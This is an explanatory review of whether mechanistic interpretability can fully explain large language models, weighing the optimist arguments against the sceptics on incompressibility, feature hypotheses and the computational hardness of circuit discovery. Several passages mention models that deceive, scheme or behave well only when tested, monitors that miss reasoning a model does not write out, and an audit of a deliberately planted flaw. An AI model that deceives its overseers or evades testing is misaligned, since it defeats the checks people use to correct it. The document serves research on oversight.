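# Is interpretability solvable? Limits from gauge freedom, superposition and non-stationarity in large models

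## What interpretability tries to explain, and what "solved" could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation its parts carry out. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Its numerical settings, the weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Other branches of interpretability look only at inputs and outputs, or estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes the mechanistic branch by its ambition to "completely specify a neural network's computation", possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers disagree about whether this is achievable, partly because they use "solved" for several different achievements.

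In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. The weights correspond to the compiled instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the numbers the network holds while it runs to the program's memory. A reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one stands for. Olah thinks this step is arguably the central task for neural networks too.

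### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. For each position in the text, it maintains a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a vector that the model stores for the token at that position. Each layer then reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix turns it into scores for the next token. The vector at one layer for one position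 is called an activation.

Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information from one position to another. In each head, one pair of matrices (the QK circuit, for query and key) determines which positions the head reads from, and another pair (the OV circuit, for output and value) determines what it copies and how it writes the result. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back to the stream.

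A very small transformer shows what an explanation in these terms looks like. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks started from different random points and had an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the head copies what it attends to into the output. The largest number usually dominates the result, so the network answers correctly. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, in roughly 0.012 per cent of sequences.

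That account identifies a circuit. A circuit is the part of a network's graph that researchers think produces a given behaviour, where the nodes are the network's components and the edges are the flow of numbers between them. This circuit consists of the QK and OV parts that depend on the numbers' values, and excludes the terms that depend on position and the direct path from embedding to output.

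Researchers test such a claim by changing an activation, or deleting a component's contribution, while the network runs and observing the output. When Gross and colleagues set the term through which position could affect attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so the model evidently makes almost no use of the numbers' order. The same method works on larger models, but people often conclude more from it than it supports. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. An experimenter replaces the representation at one layer with a fixed value, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. The experiment does not establish that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism,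 or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to get around the refusal.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The circuit in the largest-number network can consist of whole matrices because the network does only one thing. In a language model, researchers need smaller units. Single neurons are often unsuitable because many respond to unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore usually look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. They model each feature as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

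Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Defining it as any property that humans can put into words excludes features that humans don't understand. If a feature is any function of the input, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and Olah objects that the first is an arbitrary mixture. Bereska and Gavves settle on units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. Without some agreement on what counts as a feature, it is hard to say whether a list of features is complete or correct.

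The most widely used tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns a feature dictionary: a list of directions from which it can rebuild activations as weighted sums of a few entries. The idea comes from an older technique called sparse dictionary learning, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied to the activations of small language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and training minimises a loss $L$, averaged over many activations:

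$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one direction. The function $f$ is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

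Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the activation be $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the decoder bias zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. If the encoder's weights are the same three directions, multiplying by them gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Encoder biases of −1.6, −1.6 and 0, followed by the ReLU, leave the code $z = (0, 0, 2)$. The reconstruction is $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is exact, and the loss is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The code $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ also rebuilds the activation exactly, but its sparsity penalty is larger, giving a loss of $0.1 \times 2.8 = 0.28$. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the code with one active feature. The loss is lowest when the third entry is 1.95 instead of 2, which gives a squared error of 0.0025, a penalty of 0.195 and a total of 0.1975.

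The example also contains superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, where one feature produces a false reading of another. The activation $(2, 0)$ contains only the first feature, but its dot product with $d_3$ is 1.2, as though the third feature were partly present.

### Why a full listing is not an explanation

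Access to a network's weights is not enough to understand it. A developer can print every weight, record every activation and repeat any computation exactly. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that this is already a complete description, yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how such networks work. They thought the description was not compact enough. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses, and knowing those rules gives an understanding of the game that a list of all the games does not. They knew of no comparably short set of rules for Go, and suspected that networks with broad human-like abilities would be even harder to compress. Olah also treats the weights as the thing that needs explaining, but he is more hopeful. He argues that they are a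 finite description, and that engineers have often managed to understand very large compiled programs, including operating systems.

The largest-number networks let us quantify the difference. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. It requires no understanding, takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and guarantees the full 99.92 per cent. A second proof uses the division of the network into QK, OV and direct paths. It needs about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer, but guarantees only 95.3 per cent. A proof that relies on more of the explanation needs only about $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees just 70.2 per cent. The guarantees weaken because the explanation doesn't account for small residues in the weights, and a proof must hold even if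 these combine in the most damaging way possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. On this view, a list of every multiplication has perfect accuracy but no simplicity, because it compresses nothing.

### Four questions in one word

Asking whether interpretability is "solvable" involves at least four questions, and we can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

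A complete explanation of a network would account for everything in it that affects the output. If length does not matter, the weights themselves qualify, so the interesting question is whether something much shorter could leave nothing important out. Scores that seem close to complete can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance in its activations. But almost all of that variance lies along one dominant direction, and the SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

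A separate question is whether the explanation is unique. Statisticians call an answer identifiable if the data and the stated criteria single it out, up to trivial changes such as the order of entries in a list. Joshi and colleagues argue that experiments on a network generally narrow the possibilities to a set of hypotheses that the experiments cannot distinguish. Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One finds remainders by repeated subtraction, while the other leaves open how to find them. A program that implements the first also implements the second, so both are true of it. Non-uniqueness is more troubling when two equally detailed accounts fit all the evidence but assign different roles to the same parts.

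An explanation also has to stay correct after the experiment if people are to rely on it. Representations may shift as a conversation grows longer, and further training changes the weights. In a related test, the account of the largest-number networks held for all 151 separately trained copies, but those copies shared one architecture and one very simple task.

Finally, we can ask whether an explanation is good enough for a stated purpose. A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy may be enough for some uses but not others. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent turn towards "pragmatic" interpretability, whose supporters judge a method more by its success on measurable tasks than by whether it describes the model's internals correctly.

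An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how much results can differ between these standards. They built artificial activations from known features, using 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. As in real data, some features were much more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the right number of entries and the right sparsity. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each code and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43 per cent. The reconstruction scores therefore could not show which dictionary was closer to the truth. When every feature was equally common, however, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

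Real models have no true list of features to check against, but we can compare dictionaries with each other. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. An SAE trained on activations from 5 million tokens reconstructed them nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but by a strict criterion only 2 per cent of its features matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. The SAE trained on less data might be enough for someone who only needs the reconstruction, but it is much weaker evidence that the model contains a particular feature. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two lists converge as the data grow, but their proof assumes the disputed claim that all the best solutions share a single list of features.

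Gauge freedom means that a network's weights or internal coordinates can change without changing the function it computes. This threatens the uniqueness of an explanation. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Superposition threatens both completeness and uniqueness, because interference makes each feature harder to measure accurately and, as in the example with three directions, different combinations of features can produce the same activation. Non-stationarity is change over time in the representations or the weights. It threatens the durability of an explanation, since an account that is correct today may no longer fit the network after it processes more text or undergoes more training.

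## The view that networks can be fully explained

Some researchers think a trained network contains an algorithm that people can understand and, with enough work, fully recover. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) defines the field by this goal, saying that mechanistic interpretability "seeks to completely reverse engineer a model's computations". OpenAI also calls its own work "a very ambitious bet". The argument for the bet is roughly that training rewards a network for finding regularities in its data, that a network built on regularities has a shorter description than the list of its weights, and that people, perhaps with the help of AI systems, can understand that description.

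### From generalisation to understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the reasoning behind the first two steps. A network generalises when it uses regularities in its training data to handle cases it has not seen. The data come from a world with such regularities, so a network that generalises must have learned some of them. A network trained on randomised data can memorise them but has nothing to generalise from. They then equate structure with compressibility. A system has structure if describing the process behind its behaviour takes fewer bits than recording the behaviour. For an ideal pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of positions.

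Comparisons between networks give some support to the view that networks can be fully explained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases where different networks arrive at similar results. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. If many networks share the same mechanisms, those mechanisms should depend only on what the networks have in common, and should therefore have a simpler description than any single network. But Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. They also consider it an open problem whether training favours simple functions in general, since theorists have answered this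 only in very specific settings.

The step from compression to understanding is harder to defend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also accept that networks may memorise some answers or use collections of faulty rules of thumb, and these parts may not compress much. So the argument needs a further premise about what people can understand.

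### Amodei's essay and its deadline

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the case to a general audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Developers would scan a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, for ways around its safeguards, and for gaps in its abilities. They would then retrain it and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. He thinks behavioural tests cannot replace the scan, because a deceptive model may behave well when someone tests it.

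Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Both dates concern detection, so Anthropic could meet its goal while most of a model's computation remained unexplained. The headline of Gülen's news report, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025), makes the 2027 goal sound like a deadline for full explanation. Amodei also thinks that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risks.

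His main evidence on practical use is an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. However, these teams knew there was a flaw to find. Screening a new model, which may have no flaw or several, is harder.

Since then, Anthropic has made interpretability part of its routine testing while moving away from full explanation as the main focus. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that all its recent system cards, its published reports on model testing, include interpretability evidence. The roadmap does not list the 2027 detection goal, but this is weak evidence that the company has dropped it, since the roadmap covers only some priorities and the public version has redactions.

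Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". In the year before the update, the team shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's argument is about urgency, so a team could accept it and still believe that full explanation is possible.

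### Gao's ambitious vision

In late 2025, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a post he described as his personal opinion. He wants to "fully understand how neural networks work" and gives two reasons for preferring this to methods that produce results sooner.

One of Gao's reasons is that researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour which hypothesis about it is true, for example whether it is scheming against its developers. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the results can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. His other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better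 chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao admits that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can test an explanation of a feature by using it alone to predict the feature's activations, substituting these predictions for the real activations, and checking whether the model still performs as well. They can test an explanation of a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so the field uses weaker ones. Gao wants it to move gradually to stricter tests.

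Gao takes the score of zero as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve. An unreachable goal would also produce a zero, so the score alone can't settle whether the optimists or the sceptics are right. Better evidence would be progress on weak tests that carries over to stricter ones. Gao's own example is the much smaller circuits his team found in language models that it trained with most weights set to zero. He hopes to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, and use what he learns to do the same for GPT-2. Posting as leogao, he adds in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that fully interpreting even a GPT-3-level model could greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition. This route works only if lessons from small, purpose-built networks also apply to ordinary ones. Gao guesses that they will,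 but he concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

Other optimists make different claims. Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the field, argues in *On optimism for interpretability* that it can engineer frontier systems that people understand. Success would not show that anyone can explain existing systems. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of how networks learn, but they don't want it to describe everything, because a map showing every detail of the world would be as large as the world.

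### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the missing premise about human understanding as a conjecture. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts that a machine understands and $C_H$ the set that a person understands. A capable machine may well have concepts outside $C_H$, but people can learn many of these with effort and a good explanation. Others may affect what the machine does and yet be impossible to translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this possible subset alien concepts, $C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$.

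The strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence contains implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version covers only most of the important behaviour. Both versions allow people enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools.

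Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the project needs at least the weak version. They say it is unclear how researchers could proceed if most of a model's concepts were alien, and that a convincing argument against the weak version should lead researchers to consider changing direction. They give no argument that either version is true, and they do not define the complexity class.

They do offer an analogy with computing, drawn from David Deutsch. A universal computer can run any program that another one can, and perhaps some minds can likewise explain any other mind of the same class. But running a program is different from understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have only the kind of complete record from which Lillicrap and Kording gained no understanding. The analogy makes it plausible that people could reproduce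 what a network does, but the conjecture is that they could also explain it.

It is also hard to think of an experiment that could refute this view. If a feature clearly affects a model's output but no one can describe it, the feature might be alien to human understanding, or researchers might not have found the right explanation yet. A persistent pattern would be stronger evidence, such as the share of unexplained computation growing as models became more capable, despite better tools. To test the weak version, researchers would also have to decide what "most" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as one possible measure, but Delisle and Tan's autoencoders show that a near-perfect score can hide a large omission. The weak version also would not satisfy everyone who wants full explanation for safety, because the part that people could not understand might include the computation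 behind a deception.

### Who does the work, and who understands the result

Fully explaining a large network would take far more work than people could do by hand. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At ten seconds each, reading a billion labels would take one person over 300 years without a break. Anthropic already uses an AI system to label features. Amodei also expects models to contain millions of circuits and wants to automate the search for them.

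If AI systems can do this work, slow progress by human researchers is a poor guide to what is possible. One commenter on Gao's post argues that a line of research is promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". There is some evidence for this from a neighbouring field. In 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. But those agents could measure their progress by how well the trained model performed. In interpretability, agents would have to rely on the weaker tests that Gao describes, and might produce incorrect explanations that pass them.

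Automation also raises the question of who has to understand the explanation. Another commenter on Gao's post thinks no single person could answer every question about a model without handing questions to another system, because the model contains more detail than a person can keep in mind. The commenter thinks that looking up the relevant details for each question would not be enough either, because a fully reliable answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Even a good informal argument is hard to make in practice, because in some networks other components compensate when an experimenter disables one.

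The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes explanations meant for a different reader. In one of its examples, an automated system shows a family doctor that a model's diagnosis rests on an assumption about iron deficiency. The doctor knows that the assumption does not hold for this patient's group and can ask the system to correct the model. She needs to understand only that inference, in medical terms. This is still a research plan. If it works, people will be able to challenge particular decisions, which is useful but well short of explaining the whole model.

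In the extreme case, AI systems might understand a network completely while no person does. Responding to a similar suggestion about the theory of deep learning, Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and argue that safety requires some human oversight unless we trust AI systems to police themselves. A person who can't follow an explanation has to trust the system that produced it, and that system may need explaining too.

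### What the view has to show

To show that networks can be fully explained, optimists need explanations of whole models that pass the strict tests on which every technique now scores zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations cover the network, but people usually deal with a larger system that may include tools, repeated sampling or several models working together. So even a full account of the network might not explain what that system does.

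Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a trained network contains its own explanation, which they call the ur-explanation. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, a stricter condition than producing the same outputs. They say in a footnote that they will argue the ur-explanation is unique, but the cross-reference to that argument is broken in the conference version. The definition also needs a choice of coordinates, which gauge freedom leaves undetermined. They accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Optimists therefore have to show that the explanations suited to different readers are coarser and finer descriptions of one mechanism, and that no equally detailed rival fits as well.

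Gao in particular wants knowledge that will outlast current models. Simon and colleagues review encouraging similarities between networks, but two models with similar representations overall can still differ in the circuit that a safety argument relies on.

A complete, unique and lasting explanation would presumably serve almost any purpose. Defenders of this view still have to show that it would offer something that methods requiring less work cannot, and that it will arrive in time to matter. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he bet on reliable diagnosis by 2035.

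## The view that complete explanation is out of reach

For optimists to be right, a trained network must have a description much shorter than its weights, and researchers must know what kind of description to look for and have a practical way of finding it. Sceptics argue against each of these three conditions.

### Incompressibility

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it rests on a flawed assumption. They doubt that an AI system's reasoning consists of specific processes that a person could follow. Their case amounts to this argument:

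Premise 1: A large model's behaviour comes from a huge number of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections.

Premise 2: Any description of such a system that is short enough for a person to grasp leaves out much of what those connections do.

Premise 3: The missing detail includes the handling of rare cases that no simple rule covers.

On this view, any description a person can grasp is incomplete and likely to fail in the unusual cases where safety problems often arise.

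Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph of text takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could perhaps make the model itself far smaller.

Premise 2 holds for nearly any network with random weights. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only $2^{n-k}-1$ strings shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a description that saves more than $k$ bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But a trained network isn't random, because training fits its weights to data full of regularities. Having many interacting parts doesn't rule out a short description either. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells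 that switch on and off, can have millions of cells, yet the rules for how they change fit in a few lines.

Some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence suggests that networks are partly compressible. They note that models often keep largely the same overall behaviour after losing entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. The same fact implies that the network contains redundant parts, which a description can leave out. But "largely the same" allows for changes in rare cases, so this evidence does not refute premise 3.

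Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a good reason to expect that experiments on networks will be easy to run and repeat. But people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, not the weights, so it is a weaker reason to expect a short explanation.

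Length remains a difficulty. A description a thousand times shorter than a terabyte would still be a gigabyte. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 15 months to finish it. But requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict, and premise 2 is much less plausible if "grasp" includes looking things up. Premise 3 is harder to answer, because even in the tiny networks that find the largest number, the shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy.

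Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model probably contribute too. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because an incomplete search would produce the same result.

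*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an advanced AI's interaction with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict it is to run the AI in that environment. Even a system with simple rules can be irreducible. In the Game of Life, for example, there is no general shortcut for working out what a pattern will eventually do. If AI agents are similar, someone could understand every mechanism in a network and still have to run it to find out what happens.

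### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if a short description exists, researchers may be looking for the wrong kind. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own views, thinks much of the work on sparse autoencoders relies on an assumption that few people would defend openly. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, reconstructs it from two claims:

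Premise 1, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents all or the vast majority of the features it uses as directions in its activation space.

Premise 2 (monosemanticity): Each of these directions has a single meaning, which a person can understand in isolation.

Conclusion: A large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model.

The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. Smith considers this well supported, but he disputes the step from "many" to "all" and also doubts premise 2. Finding thousands of features as directions is little evidence that everything else has the same form, because a method that searches for directions can only find directions.

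Chess provides an example of what a catalogue might miss. A network that plays chess probably represents the board somewhere, but it needn't contain a separate representation of the rule for moving knights. The rule may be spread across many circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal moves. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this tacit representation. He also considers AlphaZero, a chess-playing system that may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. No internal variable need record the reasons. This example is weaker evidence about networks, because AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program that calls the network repeatedly. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, but he uses AlphaZero as a clear example of computation without explicit representation.

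His main objection to premise 2 is that some variables make sense only as part of a procedure. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a direction in a network acted as a counter, someone who looked only at the texts that activated it might see no pattern. Smith found a milder problem in Pythia, a family of small language models. Within one circuit, certain features appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that produced their highest activations suggested something more specific.

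A larger SAE dictionary may not help. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with room for nine entries may learn one for each combination, such as "red triangle", and fail to show that colour and shape are separate. The standard SAE loss can favour these combined entries. If the network's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, rebuilding a red triangle from "red" and "triangle" takes two activations of 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them takes one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

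These objections weaken the case for a complete catalogue, but they don't rule out other kinds of complete explanation. Smith suggests that circuits may be the basic objects and features may sometimes be a by-product of them, in which case an account of all the circuits could still be complete. A defender of catalogues could also count every intermediate quantity as a feature. That would make premise 1 easier to defend but premise 2 harder, since many entries would mean nothing on their own.

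The weak hypothesis and superposition still stand. They are enough to support a search for a particular worrying feature, but not a plan to list every feature and check that each one is safe, because a tacit goal would not appear on the list. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, although nothing inside them need represent that goal.

In a later review of his post, Smith writes that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He also thinks he anticipated a move away from this way of thinking about SAEs. But researchers can abandon an assumption that no one has refuted, so the move adds little to his argument.

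### Computational hardness

A description in the right form could exist and still take too long to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines this possibility for multilayer perceptrons, which also form the MLP layers of transformers. It treats a circuit as a subset of neurons and studies how the time needed to find one grows with network size.

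In the basic problem, the input is a network $M$, an input vector $x$ and a whole number $u$. The task is to find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons such that $C(x) = M(x)$, or to report that there is none. Here $C(x)$ is the output when only the neurons in $C$ are working. In the global version, the two outputs must agree for every possible $x$. Trying every circuit is impractical even for a small network of 100 neurons, which has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets of neurons. A computer testing a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years.

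The version with one input is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem with that property. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists think none exists. The global version is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which is probably harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it agrees with the model on every possible input.

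| What to find or decide | One input, or a given set | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| At most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| At most $k$ neurons that together overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
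| Whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$ | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one known indispensable neuron | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The classes coNP and $\Pi_2^p$ are the counterparts of NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ for questions where a single counterexample proves the answer is no.

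Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit has few neurons. A network of a million neurons has more than $10^{53}$ possible circuits of ten neurons, and on standard assumptions, any algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows with the limits on depth and circuit size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation. For example, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

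The sceptical argument from these results is that a complete explanation requires small circuits that match the model everywhere, and since no fast method finds such circuits in every network, nobody can count on explaining every large network completely. Adolfi and colleagues don't go this far. They say their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks, and they look for easier problems that are still useful.

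The most useful of these is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. One way is to put the neurons in order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network gives the right output. If the empty one doesn't, the output must change somewhere along the way, and a binary search finds such a point. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. However, all the other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another is easier still, since it only requires running the network on each input and reading the activations. Testing whether the output for one input survives removals is also practical when the set $H$ is small, because it has few subsets.

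Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain some disappointing experiments. The automated method of Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the model's behaviour. Because the method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these can match the model on the test inputs and still fail on others.

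All these results concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to explain. Learning theory provides a precedent. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that, for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights classify a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a stronger result about functions that output yes only when several linear thresholds are all met. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions, even one allowed to output something other than a neural network. Developers train much larger networks anyway, because real data are not the worst case.

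The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Training only has to find good weights, which developers can test on fresh data, whereas a complete explanation has to hold for every input, and there is no fast general test of whether it does. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often produce conflicting or unfaithful circuits. But poor methods could produce those failures even if circuits were easy to find.

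Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply more rigorous methods to small image classifiers. They join a circuit and the full network into one model with a shared input. They then use verification software to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a small continuous region around chosen images. Their algorithm removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

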